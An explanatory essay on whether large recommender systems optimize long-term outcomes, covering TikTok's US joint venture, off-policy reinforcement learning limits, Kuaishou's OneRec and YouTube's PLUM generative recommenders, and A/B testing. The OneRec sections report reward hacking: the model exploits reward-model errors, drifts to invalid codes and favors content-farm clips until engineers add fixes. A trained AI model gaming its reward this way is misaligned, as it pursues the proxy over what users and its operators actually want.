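A new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations on January 22, 2026, after a 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of them. ByteDance kept 19.9%, while the technology company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX took 15% each. Gordon (2026) notes in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the arrangement looks a lot like one ByteDance proposed years ago.

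ByteDance licenses the recommendation algorithm to the joint venture, which has promised to retrain, test and update it on American users' data. The Justice Department relied on this promise when it concluded that federal employees may have the app on their work phones. Its opinion, *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), states that the joint venture operates independently and has revised the algorithm. Its evidence for the revision is a letter from the joint venture's lawyer, which describes "retraining, testing, and updating" as work in progress.

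The petitioners in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* dispute that independence. They allege that the American company still shares machine-learning models, software and staff with ByteDance, and that it has too few engineers to run the app alone. Part of their account comes from an anonymous former employee who lost his job and says the deal reduced the value of his ByteDance shares. No court has yet tested these allegations. The filing also quotes TikTok's 2024 statement to a court that a new team would need years to learn the source code. If that was true, the new owners are unlikely to have rebuilt the recommender within months.

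Retraining does not necessarily change what an algorithm optimizes. If the joint venture trains the same network on American data, with the same predicted actions and the same values, the model will fit American viewers better but keep the same reward and horizon. Changing the objective would require new predictions, new values or new rules. The businessman Frank McCourt, a rival bidder, proposed something like this. According to the petitioners, he wanted to move the app away from endlessly grabbing attention and toward more intentional actions by users.

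In May 2026 Senator Edward Markey complained that the joint venture had still not explained what retraining meant. In his *Letter to TikTok USDS* (Markey, 2026), he asks which models the venture will retrain, on what data and by when, and whether ByteDance still designs or trains any of them. He is concerned about Chinese influence over what Americans see, and he does not ask what the algorithm optimizes.

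## Why long-horizon reinforcement learning is hard to run on a live feed

Most recommenders that optimize for outcomes weeks ahead control very little of what people see, partly for technical reasons. A system that learns how a recommendation affects events far in the future needs more data, riskier experiments and a better model of its users than one that predicts the next click. Engineers have workarounds, but many shorten the horizon or narrow what counts as a reward.

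### Weights that multiply

A policy trained on older policies' logs needs importance weights, the ratios of new to old probabilities that YouTube uses to correct its data. The exact weight for a sequence of recommendations is the product of the weights of its steps:

w = w₁ · w₂ · … · w(T)

The weights always average 1, but their spread grows with every step. Suppose an old policy chose between two videos at random and a new one would choose the first 72% of the time. The weights are 1.44 (0.72/0.5) and 0.56 (0.28/0.5), and the average of their squares (the second moment) is about 1.2. If the steps are independent, the second moment for a whole sequence is 1.2 raised to the power of the number of steps. Dividing the number of logged sequences by this figure gives roughly the number of sequences from the new policy that would be equally informative.

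| Steps | Second moment | What a million logged sequences are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 830,000 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 38 | 26,000 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 110 |
| 100 | 83 million | less than one |

Someone can swipe past 50 short videos in half an hour. Importance sampling, a standard way to evaluate a new policy from logged data, multiplies one probability ratio per video, so the variance of its estimate can grow exponentially with the length of the session. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls this problem the "curse of horizon" and notes that cutting the sequences short reduces the variance but adds a bias that is hard to control.

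An alternative is to weight states instead of whole sequences. If states are arranged in a circle, and one policy moves mostly clockwise while another moves mostly counterclockwise, the two produce very different sequences but visit every state equally often. Each step of the data can then be corrected with its own weight, without multiplying weights across the sequence. On a feed, engineers would have to estimate how often a new policy would bring users into each of a huge number of states, using data from policies that may rarely have reached those states. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that, with a finite horizon, these methods do not necessarily have lower variance than multiplying the weights.

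YouTube's REINFORCE recommender avoids the long product of weights by keeping only the current recommendation's weight. This first-order approximation assumes that older recommenders make the later choices, and its error is small if the new policy stays close to the old one. But Chen and colleagues explain that they cannot keep the policy close because videos and viewing habits change too fast.

Keeping a few more weights seems to help slightly. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, from the Russian company AI VK, compares products of up to 1, 5, 10 and 15 weights on a public music-listening dataset. The estimated reward per session was 0.625 with 1 weight, 0.629 with 5 and 0.631 with 10, then fell slightly with 15.

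Q-learning and SARSA avoid these long products by learning from one pair of visits at a time. But each estimate includes the estimate for the next visit, so errors accumulate. If every update overstates the value by 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.95, the final estimate is too high by 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2. Ie and colleagues, who used SARSA at YouTube, warn that very long horizons are "often problematic for any RL method".

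### Finding the effect of one recommendation

Suppose 70% of users return the next day, and a change to the feed raises this rate by 0.1% of its value, to 70.07%. With the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power), the number of users needed in each group is about

n = 16 · p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the return rate and δ is the absolute change. Here that is 16 · 0.7 · 0.3 / 0.0007², or about 6.9 million. A large service can manage that for a change to the whole feed, but a learner has to assign credit to parts of it. If each user sees 200 recommendations a day and all contribute equally to the effect, the numbers are:

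| What changes | Relative rise in the return rate | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 recommendations | 0.1% | 6.9 million |
| 20 of them | 0.01% | 690 million |
| One of them | 0.0005% | 270 billion |

The last figure is more than thirty times the number of people alive. A learner can pool posts that have something in common instead of running a separate experiment for each one. But pooling works only to the extent that the posts affect people in the same way.

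Maystre and colleagues at Spotify compared two ways of choosing a single podcast recommendation that live tests had already shown to differ in their long-term results. They tried to detect that difference in users' total podcast listening over the next 60 days, but could not, even with 2.56 million samples. They liken the task to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health.

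Counting only time spent on the recommended show made the estimates much more precise. Spotify's method, which separately estimates whether users try a show and whether they stick with it, had a standard error over 350 times smaller than that of the total-listening method. Because the data requirement grows with the square of the standard error, Spotify's method needs about 120,000 times less data. It keeps the 60-day horizon, but its reward covers only one show.

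More data alone does not show which recommendation led someone to listen. A person may find a podcast through a banner, forget it, and take it up again after a reminder on the search page. Spotify credits a recommendation only with listening that would not have happened otherwise. For new shows, that is nearly all of the listening, because people from whom Spotify withheld the promotion were about a tenth as likely to discover the show. For shows that someone already follows, much of the listening would have happened anyway. Maystre and colleagues had analyzed past data on such shows but had no live evidence that their method works for these shows.

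### Experimenting on real people

A learner can't discover a better strategy if its data contain nothing similar. A catalog the size of YouTube's, about 100 million videos in 2019, is too large for the simplest remedy, which is to show some items at random. If a service made 10 billion recommendations a day and chose 1% of them at random, each video would get one random showing a day on average. Even if each random recommendation completed a different pair of videos shown in sequence, covering every possible pair would take more than 270,000 years.

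Choosing videos at random would expose people to inappropriate ones, as Chen and colleagues point out. YouTube therefore fills part of a page with the highest-scoring videos and draws the rest at random from others with high scores. This sampling had no significant effect on how long people watched, but the data it produces cover only small departures from what the system already does. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated learner had to show left-wing users a run of right-wing posts they seldom clicked before the strategy worked. A service that samples only high-scoring items would gather little evidence that such a sequence works.

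Having many options makes learning harder even in small simulations. Ie and colleagues compared two learners that chose three items for a page, in a simulation with only 1,140 possible pages. The first learned a separate value for every page and, in theory, would eventually have found the best policy, but it collected 2.2% more engagement than random choice. The second calculated a page's value from the values of its items. It collected 6.3% more engagement than random choice and trained about six times faster than the first.

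Catalogs and tastes also change before long-term results are available. A model trained on 60-day outcomes can learn only from recommendations at least 60 days old. Netflix's GenRec gives some idea of how quickly a model becomes outdated. It adds frequent training to a language model that Netflix updates less often. According to Li and colleagues, the added training improved ranking accuracy by 35% to 50% when the underlying model was fresh, and by roughly 80% two weeks later. They attribute part of the growing gap to changes in what is popular and in what members like. The early signs that Spotify uses in *Impatient Bandits* reduce the delay only as long as they still predict long-term outcomes.

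### Simulators and offline scores

Game-playing programs can learn from millions of practice games, but a recommender has no comparable model of its users to practice on. Chen and colleagues considered realistic simulation "non-viable" at YouTube. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used an existing ranker at Pinterest to simulate users over a short horizon. The ranker predicts a person's reaction to a video, the simulator adds that reaction to the person's recent history, and the ranker predicts the reaction to the next video. A Q-learning policy was trained on these simulated users with a discount factor of 0.75, which gives an effective horizon of about four videos.

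A live test on 40 million users compared the RL policy with a version that ranked videos by the predicted chance of an immediate save. The RL policy's reward was also the predicted chance of a save, so most of the difference should come from the longer horizon. With the RL policy, users saved 3.7% more videos, watched 15.8% more videos for at least ten seconds, and watched 8.9% more videos overall. The simulator had correctly predicted that all three would rise, but it had predicted increases of 4.8%, 9.1% and 2.9%, so the rise in videos watched overall was three times as large as predicted.

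Pinterest's simulator is less suited to longer horizons. It represents a person by a fixed summary of their interests and a list of their recent reactions. Only the list changes, so a simulated user's taste cannot change in a lasting way, and the policy could not have learned to cause such a change.

Noise in user behavior was a problem even with simulated users. The policy had not improved after 500,000 samples when the reward was 1 for a save and 0 otherwise, but it improved steadily when the reward was the predicted probability of a save.

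Companies can also estimate a new policy's performance from logs before they show it to anyone. AI VK's engineers did this in three ways, comparing their RL model with a supervised model trained on tracks that people liked or finished. The figures are estimated rewards per session:

| Method of estimation | Supervised model | RL model | Advantage of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | 1.332 | 1.468 | 10% |
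| Simulated users | 0.538 | 0.540 | 0.2% |
| Both combined | 0.618 | 0.631 | 2% |

The RL model does better in all three estimates, but the size of its advantage varies fiftyfold. The real sessions earned an average of 0.586, so the estimates from importance weights are implausibly high. The engineers blame the limit they placed on the weights and their imperfect reconstruction of the old policy. They have not run a live test, so nobody knows which estimate is closest.

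Offline evaluation is much easier with a one-step horizon. Pinterest's weight tuner chooses one of 49 settings for each request. To test a policy, Zhou and colleagues take logs of randomly chosen settings and keep only the requests where the policy would have made the same choice. About one request in 49 qualifies, which leaves plenty of data, and the estimates agreed well with live results. Evaluating a strategy over two requests in a row would require both choices to match, which happens once in 2,401 cases, and a match on five in a row happens once in about 282 million.

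### Several models on one page

The value of a recommendation also depends on what other parts of the app do later. At Spotify, separate teams run the home page, search and the playlists, and each improves its own short-term results. Recommending a podcast may be worthwhile only if another team's model shows it to the listener again next week.

Suppose a listener spends 10 hours a month on podcasts. If only the home page changes, and starts promoting unfamiliar shows, listening falls to 9 hours because the listener tries the shows and forgets them. If only the search page changes, and starts reminding the listener about shows, listening falls to 9.5 hours because few shows are worth a reminder. If both pages change, listening rises to 14 hours. Two teams that test these changes separately will each reject their own.

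Spotify's workaround is for each team to make the best choice it can, assuming every other team's system stays the same. Maystre and colleagues describe this as a form of coordinate ascent, which improves one part of a system at a time. It needs no central planner and can produce steady gains, but it can't find the combination in the example, where neither change helps without the other.

### What engineers chose in 2025 and 2026

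Ben Ayed and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning "remains scarce" in very large live recommenders because exploring hundreds of millions of items is difficult and rebuilding systems designed for supervised learning is expensive. Their method reuses the existing ranker, partly to avoid that expense.

Other researchers at Pinterest have mostly chosen simpler methods. Jiang and colleagues cite the noise in retention data and train on whether people return to posts they saved. Wang and colleagues also use supervised learning, and add that rewards designed for one part of the app may not suit another, since people use search and the home feed for different purposes. Zhou and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0 because their system changes only the current page and they wanted immediate engagement. A short list of settings also lets staff review what the system can do and reverse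 a change quickly.

Li and colleagues at Netflix put off RL because of its training cost, and they also cite the simplicity and stability of weighting their training examples instead. These reasons had little to do with the horizon.

These accounts help identify the obstacles, but they don't show how often companies overcome them. Four of the five papers come from Pinterest, and engineers who propose an alternative to RL have a reason to stress its difficulties.

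### From hard to absent

YouTube, Kuaishou and Spotify have all improved their live results by counting later rewards, so critics of the manipulation story can't argue that long-horizon learning is too difficult for any real feed. The difficulties still make some kinds of long-horizon learning much less likely than others, though some of these difficulties are easing.

Cheaper computing removes Netflix's stated objection to RL and makes it possible to plan at the moment of recommendation. AI VK's engineers had a model sample several possible eight-track continuations of a listening session, then play the first track of the one with the highest predicted reward. With enough samples, the short-sighted supervised model slightly outperformed the RL model. The engineers used the same simulated listeners to choose the continuations and to score the results, so this does not show that real people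 would be more satisfied. But it shows how a company could lengthen a recommender's horizon without retraining it. The engineering work is also getting cheaper, now that language-model agents write and test changes to YouTube's ranker.

Better models of users would make simulators more reliable and rewards less noisy, but they can't supply information missing from the data, such as how people would respond to months of recommendations that no service has ever made.

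More data helps only a little. With a second moment of 1.2 per step, doubling the logs allows sequences about four steps longer at the same precision, and ten times the data adds about 13 steps. A company also can't collect data indefinitely, because the number of users is finite and old records become less useful as tastes change.

Faster computers will not reduce the number of users needed to measure one post's effect on retention, because the limit is statistical. This limit matters much less for broad choices. Kuaishou's policy, for example, adjusts a handful of ranking weights that affect every video a person sees, so its effects are large enough to measure with millions of users. A long-horizon learner on a big service could plausibly learn that showing more political outrage, or more cooking, brings a certain kind of user back. It is far less likely to learn which particular posts,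 in which order, would change that user's views over several months.

A company can also avoid most of these obstacles by giving the ranker a dense surrogate, a signal that is early and frequent. Maystre and colleagues compare this with medical trials that measure blood pressure because heart attacks are rare and take years to occur. Suppose a change raises the share of visits that include a save from 30% to 30.3%, and also raises next-day returns by 0.1%. Detecting the extra saves takes about 370,000 users per group, compared with 6.9 million for the extra returns, and the result is available the same day.

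As with YouTube's reward for variety, analysts work out which short-term rewards serve a long-term goal, so the ranker needs only a short horizon to optimize for it. This approach may extend further, because Pinterest's rebuilt data system makes it practical to try rewards that cover several days or count return visits.

A ranker trained on a surrogate gets credit for long-term effects only when they change the surrogate. If saves stand in for retention, the ranker gets no credit for a post that brings someone back without being saved, and full credit for a saved post even if the person never returns. It can't learn that a particular change in taste would improve retention next month. But if analysts choose as the surrogate a behavior that becomes more common as people's tastes change in a certain direction, even a short-sighted ranker will favor posts that produce that behavior.

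## Generative recommenders trained on preferences

A ranker in a staged pipeline can only choose among the few hundred items that earlier stages pass to it. Since 2024, several large services have begun to replace some or all of the pipeline with a generative recommender, a sequence model that generates recommendations in much the same way a language model generates words. Engineers often finish its training with reinforcement learning methods borrowed from language models. Such a system can control more of the decision than a ranker does and search the whole catalog for items that score well. Whether it also optimizes for longer-term outcomes depends on the reward used in training.

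Much of this work goes back to HSTU, a model Meta researchers published in 2024. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* as a model of a single stream of user events. Such networks improve more with size than older recommender networks do, which made it worthwhile to build much larger ones.

Kuaishou had practical reasons to replace its old recommendation pipeline with a generative system. More than half of the pipeline's computing resources went to storing data and moving it between stages. Hundreds of objectives were introduced at different stages and often conflicted. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the generative system costs 10.6% as much to run.

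### Turning videos into codes

A language model chooses each word from a fixed vocabulary, but Kuaishou has billions of videos and constantly gets new ones, so a recommender can't have a separate output for each. OneRec instead represents a video with three codes, each a number from 1 to 8,192.

The codes come from an embedding of the video's caption, speech, on-screen text and images. Kuaishou adjusts the embeddings so that videos with similar audiences are close together. It then finds the nearest of 8,192 reference points, and that point's number becomes the first code. Next, it subtracts that point from the embedding and matches the remainder to the nearest point in a second set of 8,192, which gives the second code. It repeats this step on what is left, using a third set of points, to get the third code.

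If a video's embedding were the single number 7.3 and the first set of reference points were 0, 5 and 10, the nearest point would be 5, leaving 2.3. If the second set were −2, 0 and 2, the nearest point would be 2, leaving 0.3 for the third set. A video at 7.1 would share the first two codes. The first code stands for a broad category, and the others narrow it down.

Training teaches the model to predict the codes of a video the user watched, given the user's history h:

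P(video) = P(c₁ | h) · P(c₂ | h, c₁) · P(c₃ | h, c₁, c₂)

If the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the video's probability is 0.01. To make recommendations, the model keeps the most probable codes at each step and produces up to 512 candidate videos.

At this stage the model only learns which videos people watched among those the old recommender showed them. The *OneRec Technical Report* notes that this prevents the model from exceeding the old system's limits. Kuaishou uses preference training to get past them.

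### Best and worst lists

*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which generated a list of five videos in order, each depending on the ones before it. It was trained on lists that had gone well, for example because people watched at least five of the videos or stayed long enough in total.

Language-model developers often collect preferences by asking people to compare two answers. Feed users can't make that comparison because they see only one list per request. Deng and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on past behavior to predict how a user would respond to a list. It estimates watch time for the list and the chances that the user will view, like or follow. The model combines information across the list's five videos before making these estimates, so a list's score can differ from the sum of the scores its videos would get separately.

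For 1% of the training data, OneRec generates 128 lists and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring list W and the lowest-scoring list L form a preference pair. The update rule is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(W) / π_old(W) ] − β · log[ π(L) / π_old(L) ] )

Here π and π_old are the probabilities under the new and old models, β sets how strongly the preference counts, and σ turns any number into a probability. Before the update, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and the new model makes W twice as likely and L half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22. The model then generates new lists, and the process repeats.

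In a live test on 1% of Kuaishou's main traffic, OneRec increased total watch time by 1.21% without preference training and by 1.68% with it. The reward model was less reliable about likes. It predicted that preference training would raise the chance of a like for the best generated list from 6.6% to 12.0%, but Deng and colleagues acknowledge that live results for likes and similar interactions were weak.

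This reward is a total over one list, so the system can plan within the list. Suppose one list has five videos that would each hold a user for 20 seconds, for a total of 100. Another list opens with a video that holds the user for only 10 seconds but raises the next four to 25 seconds each, for a total of 110. The list-level reward is higher for the second list, but a ranker that scores each video separately would miss the first video's effect on the others. The reward still doesn't count anything after the fifth video.

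### Scoring one video against a group

By June 2025 Kuaishou had returned to generating videos individually. It also replaced the list-level reward with a P-Score, which a neural network calculates for one user and one video. Kuaishou's engineers present the P-Score as a personalized alternative to hand-weighted sums of predicted reactions. But for fixed weights w, the score that minimizes their published loss function is

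P-Score = Σ w(t) · P(t) / Σ w(t)

where P(t) is the probability of reaction t, such as a click, a long view or a like. If a long view has weight 1 and probability 0.5, and a like has weight 3 and probability 0.04, the score is 0.62/4 = 0.155. Up to a constant, this is the value model that Facebook and X use. The engineers' list of reactions is incomplete, but every reaction they name is immediate.

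The update rule is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training. For each sampled user, OneRec generates a group of videos, typically 512. Each video's advantage is its P-Score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then tries to raise

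average over the group of A · π(video) / π_old(video)

which makes videos with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A limit on the ratio keeps any one update from changing the model too much.

In live tests, training on the P-Score raised time in the app by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite, a lighter version of the app, compared with OneRec without the P-Score. But the trained generator by itself only matched the old pipeline. OneRec surpassed the pipeline, by 0.54% and 1.24% respectively, when it added what is effectively a ranking stage, in which the reward model picked the best of the generated videos before users saw them.

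Much of this improvement came from fresher recommendations. At busy times, Kuaishou had been showing people results saved from earlier requests, and OneRec replaced these with new ones. Compared with a version of the old pipeline that always calculated new results, OneRec's advantage shrank to 0.20% and 0.55%. Its gains in LT7, a seven-day measure of retention, fell from 0.05% and 0.08% to 0.03% and 0.02%. Kuaishou considers a 0.01% change in LT7 significant, so these are real effects, but the engineers measured LT7 without including it in the reward.

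### When the model exploits its reward

A model trained to maximize a learned reward will exploit some of the reward's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. Kuaishou saw a mild case when it used the predicted chance of a view as the only reward. Training the model on its own latest outputs, instead of those of a fixed earlier model, raised the predicted chance by 5.6%, from 0.226 to 0.239, but the live gain in app time rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%.

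*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar gap in a production recommender. Ordinary GRPO improved some reward-model scores but had no significant effect on what users did. A version that updated the recommender only when the reward model seemed reliable increased the main engagement measure by 0.43%.

As one safeguard, Kuaishou continues the imitation training alongside the reward training, which keeps the model close to what people have watched. Another safeguard encourages the model to generate valid codes. Three codes allow about 550 billion combinations, most of which match no video. Reward training pushed probability away from low-scoring videos so strongly that more than half of the generated codes became meaningless. The engineers added a reward for valid codes, at first only for the five most probable of 128 outputs. Those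 five soon became 100% valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell, because the model had learned to produce valid codes where they were rewarded. Rewarding five outputs chosen at random instead brought overall validity to 95%.

OneRec also tended to show more clips from content farms, which repackage other people's videos. When such clips exceed a set share of recommendations, Kuaishou now multiplies their P-Scores by a number below 1. This reduced the clips' exposure by 9.59% with little effect on viewing time. The fix depended on someone noticing the problem and being able to label the clips.

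### Learning from real reactions

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the more basic change of rewarding the model for what users did instead of what a reward model predicts. The main signal is play time. Longer videos tend to get more of it, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length.

Suppose someone watched ten earlier half-minute videos for 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25 and 30 seconds. If they watch a new one for 22 seconds, that viewing is at least as long as eight of the ten, so it scores 0.8. Viewings that score in the top quarter of a training batch get an advantage of +1, those of videos that the user marked as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0.

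With the usual update rule, the size of the update that lowers a disliked video's probability, π, grows roughly as 1/π, so a video that the model would almost never show can disrupt the whole network. Kuaishou's new rule, gradient-bounded policy optimization, replaces 1/π with about 1/(1 − π), which makes the update about a thousand times smaller at a probability of 0.001. In tests on public data, Zheng and colleagues found this rule more stable than competing rules and about as accurate.

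The choice of reward affected the outcome. On the main Kuaishou app, training on real play time increased app time by 0.30% and comments by 0.9%, relative to the earlier OneRec. Training the new network on the P-Score instead increased app time by 0.27% and comments by 15.5%.

The results also depended on which system's recommendations people were reacting to. When the model learned only from reactions to the old pipeline's recommendations, app time rose by 0.17% but comments fell by 5.0%. When the data included reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, app time rose by 0.23% and comments rose by 6.4%. Learning from reactions to its own recommendations creates a feedback loop, but each recommendation still gets credit only for its own viewing.

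The full OneRec-V2, which has a larger network, increased app time by 0.47% and 0.74% on the two apps, and LT7 by 0.07% and 0.03%. Its engineers acknowledge that the system relies on rules to connect immediate rewards with later ones, and that the model does not itself optimize for the long term.

### PLUM at YouTube

YouTube's generative recommender, PLUM, uses semantic codes too but has no RL stage. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, start from a Gemini language model and add the codes to its vocabulary. They continue its training on a mixture of watch histories and video descriptions, so that it connects the codes with ordinary language. Finally, they train it to predict the codes of the next video a user clicked, with the loss

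−r(user, video) · Σ log P(next code)

Engineers designed the weight r by hand as a reward based on signs of engagement and satisfaction. In practice, YouTube samples clicks for training in proportion to r, so a click with r = 0.8 appears four times as often as one with r = 0.2. Like Netflix's weighted training, this is equivalent to REINFORCE without the correction for older recommenders. He and colleagues describe r only as a score for a single click, but they do not disclose which signals it contains, so it could include one about later visits.

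PLUM supplies candidates that YouTube's other models then rank, so it has much less influence on the final page than OneRec. In live tests, adding PLUM's candidates increased the number of engaged users by 0.07% for long videos and 0.28% for Shorts, compared with adding the same number of candidates from the best older generator.

If r covers only the click and the viewing that follows, YouTube has reversed its 2019 arrangement, in which a generator that counted several hours of rewards supplied candidates to a ranker that counted only immediate ones. Now a short-sighted generator supplies candidates to the Learned Ranking Function, which may look a few days ahead. YouTube has also tried PLUM as a ranker. *Token Factory* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version trained to predict whether a user will click a given video, which is ordinary engagement prediction with a language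 model.

### How much traffic these models handle

In mid-2025 OneRec handled about 25% of requests on Kuaishou's main feeds and all requests in its local-services section, which sells things like restaurant deals.

The Chinese retailer JD has gone further and fully deployed a recommender on its home page that was trained with a GRPO-like method. The system, described in *GenRec: A Preference-Oriented Generative Framework* (2026), generates a page of products at a time. It is different from Netflix's ranker of the same name. Recommenders that generate written reasoning before choosing items are at an earlier stage. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) reports that one increased revenue in a ten-day test on 5% of traffic in part of Kuaishou's local services.

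YouTube runs PLUM on several of its main surfaces but has not published what share of its recommendations come from it. When He et al. wrote the PLUM paper, an older retrieval model still contributed to most of what YouTube showed.

### What "reinforcement learning" means here

| System | What earns reward | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec, February 2025 | Predicted viewing, likes and follows | One list of five videos |
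| OneRec, June 2025 | Weighted average of predicted reactions | One video |
| OneRec-V2 | Measured play time, minus dislikes | One video |
| PLUM | Hand-designed score for a click | Apparently one video |

None of these rewards is a return visit. Kuaishou's engineers call their method reinforcement learning, and the term is correct, but the objective is

maximize over π: E[ R(h, video) ]

This is the contextual bandit's objective, usually with a learned model R in place of a real click. Reinforcement learning for language models often has the same form, with one answer and one reward. The recommender chooses three codes in turn, but the user sees nothing until all three are complete, so this sequence of decisions doesn't extend the horizon. Zheng and colleagues define the task the same way, as training on the next item with rewards from a "frozen teacher model".

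During this training, the user's history h is fixed. The generated videos go to the reward model rather than a person, so a recommendation cannot change what the user will like next. The training therefore lacks the path in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram from recommendation to changed tastes to later reward.

The way Kuaishou calculates advantages further reduces the reward for changing users. If someone became easier to please and all four P-Scores in the example rose by 0.1, the advantages would stay the same. OneRec-V2 compares users with their own past viewing, so someone who began watching everything for longer would soon face a higher baseline. A general increase in a user's appetite for videos therefore brings the model no lasting benefit. Neither calculation removes every incentive, though, because a change that helped only some videos would still affect the comparison.

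Some systems also change the reward. Li and colleagues at Netflix added their long-term weights partly because they worried that plain imitation would favor binge-watching over discovery. Wang and colleagues designed Pinterest's rewards for later activity to work with any recommendation model, so a company could use them to train a generative one.

### A stronger search with the same horizon

Critics of the claim that recommenders manipulate users can reasonably say that little has changed, because the models, though larger, still choose what a user is likely to react to now. A defender of Russell's argument can reply that optimization pressure also depends on how extensively a system searches and how much of the feed it controls, and that both have increased.

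When OneRec's engineers made the system search harder by increasing the number of videos it generated per request from 8 to 512, the P-Score rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Reward training has a similar effect because it shifts the candidates themselves toward high scores. With predicted views as the reward, it added 0.49 percentage points to app time when the model generated 32 candidates, but only 0.09 points with 512, when selection already accounted for most of the improvement.

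Searching through more candidates finds more of what users want, but also more of the reward model's mistakes. Suppose each score is the sum of the candidate's real value to the user and an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of 8 random candidates will on average be 1.0 standard deviation above the mean in real value and overrated by the same amount. For the best of 512, both figures are about 2.15. The user gets a better recommendation, but the company overestimates the improvement by more. If a few videos have very large errors, as clickbait might, a larger search will mostly find those.

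Outcomes that the reward leaves out can also get worse. In a separate test, Kuaishou sent every request in a small group to OneRec-V2. On the main app, likes rose by 15% and comments by 29% compared with the earlier OneRec, but views of new videos with no track record fell by 45%. Recommendations also became more tightly clustered. These results resemble the problem with incomplete objectives that Russell warned about, and they occurred with a horizon of only one video.

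Other systems recommended a wider range of items, though. JD's GenRec increased the exposure of less popular products by 10%. At YouTube, 95% of PLUM's impressions were spread across 2.6 times as many videos as the older generator's, and 13 times as many for Shorts. Generative models therefore don't necessarily narrow a feed, and the outcome seems to depend on the reward and on how else the company adjusts the results.

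The new design could make it easier to optimize for a longer horizon. In a staged pipeline, engineers would have to change several models with different goals, while in OneRec they can add a new goal to the reward. The OneRec-V2 team says it intends to move toward long-term value, and Kuaishou has already trained a policy on how soon people return. That policy could only adjust a few ranking weights, but a generative model with the same reward would choose the videos directly.

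It would still face the statistical limits on measuring a single video's effect on retention. Semantic codes might help somewhat, because the model can combine evidence across all videos that share a first code.

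## A/B tests and holdouts as a second optimizer

Kuaishou's engineers measured seven-day retention in live tests of OneRec, though they did not train the model on it. A company that keeps whichever version does best on such a measure is optimizing for it, even if none of its models is trained to do so. Companies compare versions with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a service so that any systematic difference in what they do afterward comes from the version. Companies with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the long term*, which draws on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

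### From a proposal to a launch

An engineer at a video service might think the feed undervalues sharing and propose raising the weight on predicted shares from 10 to 12. The ranker would still predict only immediate reactions. To test this, the service randomly gives 1% of its users the new weight and compares them with another 1% who keep the old one. Each person stays in the same group throughout. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, though some run for months. Travel sites, for example, need longer tests because people book rarely.

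The company then applies a launch rule. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules that technology companies use. The simplest is to launch the version with the largest effect on the main business goal, such as long-term retention. Many companies also require the effect to be statistically significant, or judge the test by a proxy that responds faster than retention. Guardrail metrics block a launch if something else gets worse, such as app crashes. If the new weight passes, everyone gets it, and it becomes the baseline for the next test.

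A launch can require further changes. If another team installs a model whose predicted share probabilities are 20% lower on average, shares lose a fifth of their influence on the ranking until someone retunes their weight. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies have no agreed way to find the weights that maximize retention. Each combination needs a large, long test, and ten weights with three settings each allow 59,049 combinations. Estimates from past data are more precise, but differences between heavy and light users bias them. Experts at an earlier industry workshop did agree, as a rule of thumb, that reactions that take more time or effort, such as a long comment or a bookmark, tend to matter more for retention.

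Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can "maximize" something:

| Level | Typical measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | One reaction |
| Launch decision | Change in clicks, views or quality | 1–2 weeks |
| Team goal, measured against a holdout | Change in views, daily users or quality | 6–12 months |
| Company goal | Daily users, revenue | Quarters or years |

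It may therefore be correct to say both that a feed maximizes clicks and that it maximizes retention.

### What fifty rounds of testing can gain

Suppose a company tests 20 variants of its feed at once. Their true effects on watch time average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1%, and so does the measurement error. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of

√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14%

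The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking variant appears to raise watch time by about 0.26%. Half of the variation in the measurements is error, so on average half of the winner's apparent gain is luck, and its true effect is about 0.13%. If the company launches the winner and repeats the process fifty times with new variants, watch time rises by

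1.0013⁵⁰ − 1 ≈ 7%

Adding up the measured gains instead would suggest an increase of about 14%. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) notes that companies use estimates of such cumulative effects to decide where to invest, so the error can skew those decisions.

Chou and colleagues avoid it by splitting each test's users, using one part to choose the winner and the other to measure the winner's effect. They used this method to compare launch rules on 123 past tests at Netflix. One new rule would have produced an estimated 33% more cumulative gain than the old one, and Netflix adopted it. Netflix was thus also optimizing how it selects changes.

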